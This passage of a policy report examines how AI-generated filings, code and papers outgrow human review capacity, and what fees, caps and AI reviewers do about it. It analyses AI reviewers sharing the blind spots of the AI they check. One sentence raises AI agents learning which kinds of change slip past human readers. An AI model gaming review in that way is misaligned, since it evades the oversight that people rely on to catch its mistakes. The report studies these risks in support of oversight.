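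In a trial with benefits caseworkers, AI suggestions made answers more accurate but barely faster. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 125 people from Los Angeles nonprofits that help the public apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. The 31 who worked alone got 49 percent right, while the 94 who saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question got 70 percent right. The median time per question was 38 seconds without suggestions and 37 with them. Using a chatbot may take longer in practice, because the caseworkers in the trial did not have to type any questions into it.

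Software companies have run similar trials on code review, in which a programmer checks a colleague's changes before they go live. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, asked 29 developers to review programs with planted faults. Those who started from an AI review kept 89 percent of the issues it raised. They found more low-severity problems than developers working alone, but they did not find more high-severity ones or save any time. In another version, the researchers gave reviewers a list of every planted fault and said that AI had written it. Reviewers still saved no time because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code, which they would have to do even with a better model.

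*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which reviewers could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had pointed out. These reviewers spent 6.7 percent more time on each change because they also checked the fixes. The difference disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes for reviewers and left them visible to the code's author. Google had earlier given AI review comments to about half its developers and detected no significant change in review time, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024).

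*DeputyDev* (2025) describes a better result at the Indian health company Tata 1mg. The company's tool reviewed a third of code changes for a month, and reviews took 23 percent less time, a figure that *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) also gives. But the company was testing its own product and left out the largest quarter of changes, which may be the hardest to check.

There seems to be no comparable trial for patent search. A USPTO (2025) memo requires examiners to run an AI similarity search on ordinary applications, so there is no group without the tool for comparison. The agency's ASAP! pilot for applicants had received only 169 petitions for its 3,200 places by mid-April 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026), and one attorney described three of the ten search results as "at best tangentially relevant".

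### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In the simplest case, a reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion because a machine made it. This makes time saved hard to interpret, because a reviewer who accepted every suggestion without checking it would be the fastest.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25 percent of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to match the AI 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, a bias rate of about 7 percent across all assessments. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but it made the errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used an airplane identification task and found bias rates of 9.0 percent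 in the general public and 3.9 percent among West Point cadets.

These rates look low partly because of how the researchers calculated them. The 7 percent is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of them, for example, it would have misled the experts in 27 percent of those 140. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on questions where the AI was unsure, people who saw its output adopted wrong answers more often than not.

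People seem to be more careful with AI suggestions in their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their real work, while many of the studies that found bias used online workers with no stake in the answer. In Los Angeles, too, the students caught most of the tool's mistakes. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work. Staff with a long queue may also be less likely to make such corrections.

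Whether suggestions help overall depends on how well people do without them. In the caseworker trial, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points on average. On hard questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy from 22 to 68 percent, while a wrong one lowered it to 13. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy only from 75 to 85 percent, while a wrong one lowered it to 30. To avoid lowering accuracy overall, the chatbot would therefore have to be right about 81 percent of the time on easy questions and 17 percent on hard ones. The 81 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from only four questions. The real chatbot that inspired the trial was right 85 percent of the time, only slightly above that threshold, so an office that wants AI mainly for routine cases may gain little from it.

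### How much growth a time saving can absorb

If AI cuts the time per case by 25.9 percent, a 35 percent rise in filings cancels the saving (0.259 ÷ 0.741), and a larger rise leaves reviewers with more work than before. The table gives the break-even rise in filings for the other trials.

| Task | Change in time | Growth that uses up the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Default judgments, Los Angeles | 25.9 percent less | 35 percent |
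| Asylum transcripts, Britain | 32 percent less | 47 percent, for this step only |
| Code review, Tata 1mg | 23 percent less | 30 percent |
| Food benefit questions, Los Angeles | almost none | almost none |
| Code review, Meta's first trial | 6.7 percent more | none, since capacity falls by 6 percent |

A 35 percent gain would have covered the 14 percent rise in all federal civil filings since generative AI arrived, but not the 55 percent jump that some German social courts reported in a single year. AI-written work can grow much faster than that. Code changes tripled at one company, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The gain also comes only once, while filings can keep growing. If they grew 10 percent a year, they would cancel out the gain in a little over three years.

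The comparison is rough because the tasks are different. The students checked uncontested debt cases against a list, while a German judge has to weigh a disputed benefit claim, and a federal judge may have to work out what a self-represented plaintiff is alleging. Nobody has shown that AI would save 25.9 percent of the time on the judges' work. If the work per case also grew by 38 percent, as docket entries in self-represented federal cases have, it would cancel the whole saving even without extra filings (0.741 × 1.38 = 1.02).

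A tool also speeds up only part of the job. The two British tools together save one hour per asylum case. If a case takes ten hours of staff time, the office can decide 11 percent more cases with them, not 47 percent.

Some offices need much larger time savings than these tools have delivered. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models call centers in Missouri where people must complete an interview to get food benefits. At one center with 52 staff, callers waited 39 minutes on average, and more than half hung up. Many of them call again, which lengthens the queue. In the model, calls would have to be 75 percent shorter to bring the wait below two minutes without hiring. Shortening calls by 25.9 percent would have the same effect as adding 18 staff, but the state estimated that it needed at least 150.

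### Filers who cannot react

All these trials held the flow of work fixed. The researchers in Los Angeles chose the cases in advance, so debt collectors could not respond to a faster or stricter court by filing more cases or preparing their papers better. The trials therefore provide no evidence about induced demand.

Stricter review could also create more work without any new cases. If the tool helped the court find all the errors that plaintiffs should have corrected, the court would send back 32 of every 100 requests. If each of those came back once and took as long to review the second time, the court would have to do 132 reviews instead of 100, which would use up nearly all of the 35 percent gain. But not every plaintiff would return. In Dakar, only about a third of the rejected cases that researchers could trace came back.

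Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the Los Angeles court that could show whether staff come to trust the tool too much or stop using it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the caseworker chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. To measure induced demand as well, the Los Angeles researchers would have to compare the number of new debt cases there with the number at California courts that lack the tool.

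## When AI output outgrows the people who check it

In most of those trials, AI helped people check work that other people had written. Increasingly, AI also writes the work, and people have to approve it. Suppose a review team has 500 hours a week and checks 1,000 items at 30 minutes each. An AI tool cuts the time to 20 minutes, so the team can check 1,500. But the people who submit the items also start using AI, and submissions rise to 4,000 a week. The team can check 1,500 items and leave 2,500 unread, or it can spend 7.5 minutes on each.

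Review capacity is the number of items that qualified people can check properly in a given time. The tool raised this team's capacity by half, which would have been more than enough for a 20 percent rise in output. To keep up with 4,000 items, the tool would have to cut the time per item by 75 percent without making reviewers less careful, and the largest saving in the trials was about a third.

### The other 2,500 items

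A court would put the unread items in a queue, which would grow by 2,500 a week. After four weeks, a new item would wait more than six weeks. Waiting deters some people from suing, but it may not deter someone who can produce another item in a few minutes and loses nothing while it sits there.

The team could instead skim all 4,000 items, spending 7.5 minutes on each. Suppose 400 of the items contain a serious mistake, and a full 20-minute check always finds it. Fully checking 1,500 items picked at random would find about 150 of the mistakes. Skimming would find more if reviewers could spot more than 37.5 percent of the mistakes in 7.5 minutes. That may be realistic for a missing document or a wrong date, but it is much less likely for a flaw that a reviewer notices only after working out how the whole item fits together.

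A company that produces the items itself can also produce fewer of them. Courts can't tell people to stop suing, but a manager can run fewer AI agents until the reviewers catch up. The manager can also run more agents as soon as review gets faster. Induced demand could appear within days inside a company, because the person who notices the spare capacity also decides how to fill it.

### Forty-five times as much code

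Software companies have gone furthest in this direction. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. From July through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

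To check 45 times as much code in the same hours, people would have to spend 98 percent less time on each line. Suppose an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024. If those changes grew in step with the code, reading them at the same speed would now take 45 hours a day. Even an engineer who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have to read more than five times as fast as before.

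The pressure on reviewers may be lower than this. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not say how much of the code goes into its products without human edits, or whether a contribution is a line, a single edit or a whole set of changes. AI agents also write many tests and short-lived scripts, which may not need the same scrutiny as code that customers rely on. Still, if even a tenth of the growth is code that someone ought to read, reviewers have four or five times as much such code as in 2024.

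Claude also helps review code at Anthropic. With this much growth, it probably does a large share of the checking, and people probably give each line less attention than they used to. The volume figures can't show whether more mistakes get through as a result. To find out, a company could compare the share of changes it later had to undo or repair before AI agents took over the writing with the share afterward.

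Output has also grown quickly within 2026. SmarterX, which teaches businesses about AI, summarizes an earlier Anthropic article reporting that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged and that engineers built about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. If both figures used the same measure, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. That jump is so large that Anthropic may have counted differently the second time.

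According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't hire more reviewers when more changes arrive.

Research institutions may face a similar problem. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) predicts that scientific software will become so cheap that people treat it as disposable, which would disrupt institutional procedures such as release review and licensing. A laboratory that releases ten programs a year can send each one to a committee. If its scientists produce ten a week, the committee either delays releases or stops reading closely.

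Anthropic also has to check the AI models that its code helps to build. The company warns investors that progress could outpace its ability to measure and evaluate its models, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognize a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. A court that looks only at last year's clearance rate has the same problem, though the consequences of finding out late are less serious.

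### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is of scholarly interest, a much lighter test than a journal's. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions in September of three different years.

| September | Submissions | Growth since the previous row |
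|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | about 10 percent a year |
| 2026 | 40,363 | about 40 percent a year |

At the earlier pace, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. Some of the other 15,600 may reflect growth in the number of researchers, but Boboris reports a sharp rise in papers per author and attributes part of the growth to AI. Faster moderation did not attract the papers, since some now wait days or weeks for a moderator. Filer-side AI is adding to the moderators' work, and growth of 40 percent a year leaves little time to adapt. If a tool saved moderators 25.9 percent of their time, as the Default Assistant did for the law students in Los Angeles, that growth would use up the savings in less than eleven months.

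The September submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). Moderators see more thin papers on narrow topics and more single studies split into several articles. Some AI-written papers are dense, which makes them slow to assess.

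On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at a time. That month it received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September. Because October is a day longer, submissions per calendar day rose by only about 1 percent, but both months had 22 working days, so submissions per working day rose by the full 4.4 percent.

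One month is too short to judge the cap, but a large effect should have been visible. Suppose 1,000 people each submit one paper a month and another 50 submit ten. A limit of two would cut the total from 1,500 to 1,100. Several things could explain why no such drop occurred. Moderators could already restrict individual authors at their discretion, so the heaviest submitters may have been under limits before October. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. And if AI helps many people go from one paper a year to four, submissions will rise sharply while almost everyone stays well under the limit.

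arXiv had already tightened its rules several times. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review elsewhere. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-generated work. Submissions kept growing through all of this, though they might have grown faster without it.

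Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteers can spare, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers count toward the limit too, so a researcher who has one turned down may have to hold back a good one. The cap is crude, because it lets someone submit two worthless papers but not three excellent ones. But the flood of submissions was already delaying good papers. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv works out what is reasonable for authors who use AI and improves its moderation tools.

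### More ideas than experiments

Scientists have the same difficulty with their own ideas, which someone has to test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. The rebound in working hours is therefore close to 100 percent, but much of the extra output is at the early stages of research.

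*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, by Hall, reports that about 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so keen AI users may be overrepresented, and scientists' recollections of their backlogs are less reliable than a count would be. But the direction of the results is what one would expect when AI speeds up thinking but not laboratory work.

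Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it gains about five hours and fifteen minutes.

A backlog of hypotheses does less harm than a backlog of benefit claims, because nobody is waiting for an answer to most hypotheses, and it can even help. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year, and one idea in ten is right. If it picks ideas at random, it will find one right answer a year on average, whether it has 20 ideas or 200. But if the scientists can rank the 200 well enough that three of the top ten are right, they triple their results with the same equipment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* calls this a selection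 problem, which starts before any idea reaches a laboratory, because somebody has to decide which ideas to simulate next.

AI may be able to do some of the ranking. According to Google DeepMind, the microbiologist José Penadés gave an unpublished problem to Co-Scientist, its AI agent for generating and ranking hypotheses, in 2024. His team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. Within two days, Co-Scientist returned five explanations and ranked the team's own first. This is a single success that Google DeepMind chose to publicize. Penadés could also recognize the right answer at once only because his team had already done the experiments. For a new problem, the five explanations would have added to the backlog of hypotheses waiting to be tested.

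Laboratory capacity is harder to expand. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that animal work is much harder to automate, and that these laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Scientists in the survey also reported a shift toward safer questions. If that is partly because safe questions are easier to check, a shortage of review capacity affects which research people do as well as how long it takes.

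### Reports of security flaws

Many software makers run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report security flaws. A report used to take some skill and effort to write, so most people who sent one had at least looked for a flaw. A chatbot can now produce a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, and someone has to study the code to discover that. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-written reports.

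A flood of this kind can reduce the number of flaws that maintainers learn about, even if it includes more valid reports. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a month, four of them valid, and each takes two hours to check. The maintainers spend 40 hours and find four flaws. If AI raises the number to 100 reports, six of them valid, checking them all would take 200 hours. If the maintainers still have only 40 hours and read reports in the order they arrive, they will check 20 and find about one flaw on average.

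Better AI would change the problem without removing it. If 60 of the 100 reports were valid, checking them would be worthwhile, but the maintainers would also have to write and test 60 repairs. Meanwhile, anyone with the same AI could find the same flaws. A real flaw gets more dangerous the longer it stays open, whereas an arXiv paper can wait a few weeks without much harm.

### Can AI check AI?

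Some people expect AI reviewers to keep pace because an AI reviewer can read 4,000 items as easily as 1,000, at a cost that falls as the technology improves, so review capacity can grow as fast as output. Companies already work this way to some extent. Claude reviews code at Anthropic, and the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, takes a research project from the first idea to a draft paper and then simulates the peer review. To be useful, AI reviewers only have to do better than a tired person with 7.5 minutes per item.

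The main objection is that an AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the AI that did the work. A model that misunderstands a rule when writing will probably misunderstand it when reviewing. A model from another company might help, although the leading models learn from much of the same text.

Suppose again that 400 of the 4,000 items contain a serious mistake, which a person always finds by spending 20 minutes on the item. An AI reviewer first reads every item, wrongly flags 480 good ones, and catches 80 percent of the mistakes it can detect. People then check every flagged item and a random sample of 600 that it passed. In the last row of the table, the AI reviewer shares half of the producer's blind spots, so it can't detect 200 of the 400 mistakes.

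| | Hours that people spend | Mistakes found | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People check 1,500 items at random | 500 | 150 | 250 |
| People check the riskiest 1,500, which contain 70 percent of the mistakes | 500 | 280 | 120 |
| AI reviewer first, no shared blind spots | 467 | 335 | 65 |
| AI reviewer first, half the mistakes invisible to it | 413 | 203 | 197 |

An AI reviewer with serious blind spots still does better than people checking a random selection without AI, so the blind spots are a weak reason to do without one. But it does worse than people who know where the risks are, and adding more AI reviewers with the same blind spots hardly helps. A second copy would find most of the 40 detectable mistakes that the first one missed, but none of the 200 that neither copy can detect.

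The danger is that an office can't tell which of the last two rows describes it without checking a random sample, because in both cases the AI reviewer passes at least 3,200 items and nothing looks wrong. In a random sample of 600 passed items, people would find about 15 mistakes if the AI reviewer has no shared blind spots and about 43 if it does, a difference too large to put down to chance. Either side could be right about a particular kind of work, and an office can find out which one is by having people reread some of what its AI has approved.

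This works only if people read the sample properly. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's verdict, so the office should hide the verdict from them until they have reached their own. It should also protect the 200 of its 500 hours that the sample takes, because a manager with a growing backlog may well use them for something else. If that happens, people end up approving thousands of items that nobody has read, and the public learns very little from the approvals.

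Anthropic relies on Claude to write and review code, but according to Europa Press, it does not expect to safely use Claude to build successive generations of its most advanced models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge of that work.

### Choosing what to read

The second row of the table relies on people knowing which items are risky. Risk means the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. A change to payment code may deserve an hour of review, while a new button color deserves a few seconds. If reviewers concentrate on the items where a mistake would do the most harm, they may prevent most of the harm even if they find fewer than half of the mistakes.

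Many people already seem to do this informally, saving their attention for harder requests. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the AI's output, for example by asking it to check or revise something, after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. The other two-thirds of the output may also have been checked, because a scientist can read an answer carefully or run the code without writing back.

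Choosing what to review by risk has two weaknesses. If nobody reads the items that seem safe, nobody will learn that some of them aren't, so the office needs to check a few at random. People outside the office can also adapt. If claimants learn that reviewers read only claims above $5,000, some will split a large claim into smaller ones, which AI makes easy. Such adaptation is less of a problem inside a company, unless its AI agents learn from experience which kinds of change get through without a human reader.

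### Proofs that a computer can check

Software can check mathematical proofs in a way that it can't check most other work. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the ones before it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) states that this has greatly reduced the cost of validation and removed a critical bottleneck. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and decide whether the result is interesting. If a proof is 200 pages long and its statement and definitions fill two, the reviewer reads only those two pages, and a 400-page proof of the same theorem would take no longer to review.

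The review workload then depends on how many statements reviewers must read rather than how much the AI writes, so 4,000 short theorems would still be a lot of work for one team.

Programmers can do something similar by proving that code always meets a formal specification. But someone has to write and read the specification, which is a large part of the difficulty for many programs. Most programmers rely on tests instead, which show only that the code works in the cases they tried. If an AI writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

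Statistical tests offer a weaker kind of check for ideas in other sciences. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes Popper, a system that designs and runs a series of statistical tests to try to disprove a hypothesis. Popper scores an idea by whether it survives the tests. Most systems instead score an idea by how plausible it looks to a judge, so a fluent but false idea can do well. But Popper can only test what the available data cover, and a hypothesis about a new drug usually needs data that nobody has collected. As Hall notes, someone has to make a protein in a laboratory and try it in a living system to confirm what it does.

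A decision about a benefit claim is even further from a Lean proof. A computer can check a date, add up a sum, or apply a rule that leaves no room for judgment, such as the four-year limit for debt lawsuits in Los Angeles. It can't prove that a claimant is in too much pain to work or that a witness is telling the truth. The more of a case an office can turn into checks a computer can do, the more time its staff will have for the rest.

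## What fees, limits and redesigned intake do to demand

An office whose staff and software can't keep up can also try to reduce the number of filings by charging fees, setting limits or changing how people submit them. Britain has the clearest evidence on fees, because it introduced high ones for one kind of claim in 2013 and had to drop them four years later.

### Four years of tribunal fees

Employment tribunals hear disputes between British workers and their employers over issues like unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claims were free until July 2013, when the government began charging £390 for simple claims and £1,200 for complex ones, with the larger part due before the hearing. It wanted users to bear some of the cost and hoped to discourage weak claims. Officials had assumed that claims would fall by 1 to 5 percent for every £100 of fee, according to the UK Supreme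 Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the judgment that ended the fees.

The table shows claims by individuals, which are a better guide than the total because one group dispute can involve thousands of workers.

| Period | Fees | Individual claims per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012–June 2013 | none | about 13,500 |
| October 2013–September 2014 | full | about 4,500 |
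| October 2014–September 2015 | full | about 4,250 |
| July–September 2017 | ended on July 26 | 7,042 |
| October–December 2017 | none | about 8,000 |

The figures up to 2015 are averages based on the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017). The exact count for 2017 comes from Legal Action's *Large increase in employment tribunal single claims*. The last row is an estimate that applies the 90 percent rise reported in Employment Law Worldview's *For when the conversation flags some handy employment tribunal statistics* (2018) to the earlier level of about 4,200.

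Fees explain most of the fall. The ministry estimated that the improving economy alone would have reduced individual claims by about 8 percent, but they fell by 68 percent. From May 2014, most people also had to contact Acas, a free public conciliation service, before filing, which may have reduced claims too. But that rule stayed in force when the fees ended, and claims still almost doubled within months.

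Claims had not returned to their old level by the end of 2017. The stronger economy and the conciliation rule probably kept some people from filing, and others may not have heard that filing was free again. Even this partial recovery was more than the tribunals could handle. They dealt with 21 percent more cases in late 2017, but the number outstanding rose by about two-thirds. Employment Law Worldview, a law firm's blog, blames years of shrinking staff and resources. An office that shrinks to match demand held down by fees will not have enough people when the fees are removed.

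### Which claims disappeared

The government's forecast was wrong mainly about small claims. Its most pessimistic assumption was that every £100 in fees would deter 5 percent of claims, so a £390 fee would deter about 20 percent and a £1,200 fee 60 percent. By the second year, complaints in the £1,200 group had fallen by 64 percent, close to the 60 percent assumed, but those in the £390 group had fallen by 72 percent.

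The filing rule from the theory section explains why the lower fee deterred more people. In 2013 the median award for unlawful deductions from wages was £900. Tribunals normally ordered a losing employer to repay the fee, so a worker with such a claim would gain £900 by winning and lose the £390 fee otherwise. Ignoring the time and effort involved, the claim was worth bringing if the chance of winning was above 30 percent. But many employers never paid. An official study found that only 49 percent of successful claimants received the full amount, even after enforcement. If half of the winners got nothing, the worker would need a 60 percent chance of winning.

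Awards changed as one would expect if small claims had dropped out. The share of successful race discrimination claims that led to awards below £3,000 fell from 34 percent before the fees to 8 percent by 2015–16, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760.

The fees did not make the remaining claims stronger. About 16 percent of complaints by individuals succeeded just before the fees began, and about 13 percent succeeded in late 2015. If only weak claims had disappeared, half of the remaining claims would have succeeded, because all 16 winners in every 100 would have been among the 32 claims that remained. By this rough measure, the number of successful claims fell by three-quarters, slightly more than the number of claims. The comparison leaves out settlements, and the share of unsuccessful complaints had been rising before the fees. Still, the Lord Chancellor, the minister who defended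 the fees in court, accepted that there was no basis for saying that only stronger cases remained.

It is harder to tell whether the claims that returned after the fees ended had merit. Tribunals accepted 24 percent more claims in 2017–18 than the year before, but made awards in fewer unfair dismissal cases (536, down from 586), according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Many of the new claims were probably still waiting for a decision, so the drop in awards is weak evidence that they lacked merit.

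The fees did not encourage settlement either. Acas settled 33 percent of tribunal claims before the fees and 31 percent in 2015–16. Some people told the ministry that employers were putting off negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee. This fits the filing rule, because an employer has no reason to compensate a worker who can't afford to continue the claim.

The fees also raised little money. They brought in £9 million in 2014–15, while the tribunals cost just over £71 million. The UK Supreme Court pointed out that the ministry had not considered whether lower fees might raise more money by attracting more claims.

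In July 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that the fees had been unlawful from the start. It explained that even an affordable fee prevents access to justice if it makes bringing a claim futile or irrational, and that the government had not shown that these fees were the least intrusive way to achieve its aims. The judges contrasted them with county court fees, which start at £50 for an online claim of up to £300 and rise with the amount at stake. A sliding scale would have deterred fewer small claims. The ministry objected that people without a lawyer find it hard to value a claim at the outset, and that some claims, such as one for proper rest breaks, may have no cash value.

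An office that used a fee to offset the effect of AI would face a similar problem. Suppose a chatbot saves each user £400 worth of effort and the office adds a £400 fee. Counting both effort and fees, filing then costs chatbot users as much as before and everyone else £400 more.

### Making litigants pay afterwards

In most English courts the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, and a judge can also order a party to pay for unreasonable conduct. *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, urged judges to use that power against people without lawyers who send in masses of AI-generated documents. Buckland argued that having to pay a lawyer to write documents used to limit their number. He wants judges to distinguish between a person who honestly believes a chatbot's mistake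 and one who keeps citing a case after learning that it doesn't exist. Courts could warn everyone at the outset that careless use of AI may cost them money.

Cost orders have an advantage over fees because they don't raise the price of filing and penalise only people who have misused the system. But the threat works only on people who know about it and have something to lose. If one careless litigant in 20 has to pay £5,000, the average penalty per careless litigant is £250, the same as the tribunal's first payment for a complex claim. Someone with no savings can ignore the threat, while a homeowner with a decent case may worry about the £5,000 and give up.

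Judges would also have to read the documents before penalizing anyone for them, so the orders save time only if they discourage later filings. There are no figures yet on whether they do. Before 2013, employment tribunals could already make claimants pay for vexatious conduct, but the government still thought it needed fees to deter weak claims.

Judges can also spend less time answering bad arguments. Mach (2026) reports in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings* that in October 2026 Susan Griffin, an appeal judge in British Columbia, warned litigants that judges will not always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated argument is baseless. Shorter explanations save the court some writing, but a litigant who doesn't understand why an argument failed may well make it again.

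### Limits on the number of filings

A limit works only if filers can't get around it by using several names or companies. The American H-1B visa lottery had this problem. Employers use the H-1B visa to hire skilled foreign workers, and because Congress caps the number of new visas, the government chooses among applicants at random. Until 2020 an employer had to prepare a full petition to enter the lottery. The government then replaced this requirement with a short online registration that cost $10. Registrations rose steeply over the next few years, partly because several companies could register the same worker. In 2024 the government began to count each worker once, however many companies had registered them, and registrations fell sharply.

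The old rule rewarded duplicates. Suppose the lottery picks one registration in four. A worker with one registration has a 25 percent chance, and a worker with five has a 76 percent chance. If everyone has five, nobody's chances improve, but the office has five times as many registrations. Counting workers instead of registrations removes the reward for duplicates without excluding anyone.

Such a rule limits the number of filings but not their length. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that a cap makes each submission denser. An applicant who may file only twice a month will try to fit more claims, pages and references into each filing. The effort of writing used to limit these additions, but AI removes most of that effort. If a patent office accepts 1,000 applications every year and the time needed to examine each one grows by 10 percent a year, its workload doubles in a little over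 seven years.

Patent applicants seem to adapt in this way. According to research cited by Naito, after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Descriptions have been growing for two decades at offices that charge for claims but charge little for length. These are responses to fees, however, and nobody seems to have measured how a cap such as arXiv's affects the length or density of submissions. Filings can also get heavier without a cap, as the extra docket entries in American federal cases suggest.

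Naito simulated offices in which the number of submissions grows by 10 to 27 percent a year and the work per submission by 10 to 40 percent. In the median case, an office that only adds reviewers falls behind in the fifth year, and so does an office that also limits submissions. The model assumes that running the limit slows the growth of review capacity. If the work per submission doesn't grow, the limit keeps the office within its capacity for all 30 simulated years. The case against a simple limit therefore depends on how fast the work per submission grows, and Naito acknowledges that there is no direct evidence on this.

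In the same model, adding capacity helps only briefly. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets 2.6 years of growth. The 35 percent gain that law students in Los Angeles got from an AI tool would offset about 14 months.

Naito proposes to limit the total work instead. Software would count each submission's claims, pages and references and compare them with the typical submission in a fixed earlier period. It would multiply the three ratios, so a submission with twice the usual number of each would score 8. Submissions that score above a threshold would face an extra hurdle, such as a wait of several hours at an office that checks identity. Reviewers would work a fixed number of hours, and the submissions they didn't reach would stay in the queue. Counting requires no judgment about quality, so it takes no reviewer time and produces no AI verdict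 for anyone to check.

Waiting in person would be hardest for disabled people and for applicants who live far away or in poor countries, and it would not deter applicants with a lot to gain, since they can pay someone to wait. Naito doesn't recommend it in that form. In the simulation, the full scheme keeps an office within capacity for a median of three years longer than adding reviewers alone, but the advantage mostly disappears if applicants learn to game the score within about six years. The scheme would also likely face legal obstacles. In 2007 the USPTO adopted a rule that limited applicants to 25 claims as of right, and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

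### Forms, identity checks and automatic payments

An office can also ask people to fill in a form instead of writing freely. Most of the services that Schmitz and colleagues found under strain accept free text. A form with short fields keeps filings short and lets software check some answers. It also leaves less room for chatbot-written text, and Cohen-Sasson found signs of AI less often in complaints on court forms than in freely written ones. However, some people's problems don't fit the form.

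Digital identity lets an office enforce a limit per person, much as the H-1B rule does, and fill in details the government already has. That makes filing easier for people who qualify while stopping mass submissions under false names. It does little to stop people from submitting long documents. Four of the 12 countries that Schmitz and colleagues searched (Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea) have mandatory digital identity systems. They found AI-linked surges in 11 of the 12, so at least three of these four had one. The surges might have been larger without the identity systems, but nobody has measured that.

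A government can go further and pay a benefit without waiting for an application. Nobody then has to write a claim, and staff have fewer to read. This works for benefits that depend on facts the government already holds, such as someone's age or the birth of a child, but not for one that depends on how much pain a person is in. It can also be expensive. If 1,000 people qualify and only 600 used to apply, paying everyone raises spending by two-thirds. The law already entitles those people to the money, but a ministry that budgets for 600 has to find the extra funds.

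### What governments have done so far

Governments responded explicitly in 56 percent of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Many of these responses were narrow or nonbinding, such as guidance on how to use AI. The table shows the three main kinds of response.

| Response | Cases | Share of all 84 | Example |
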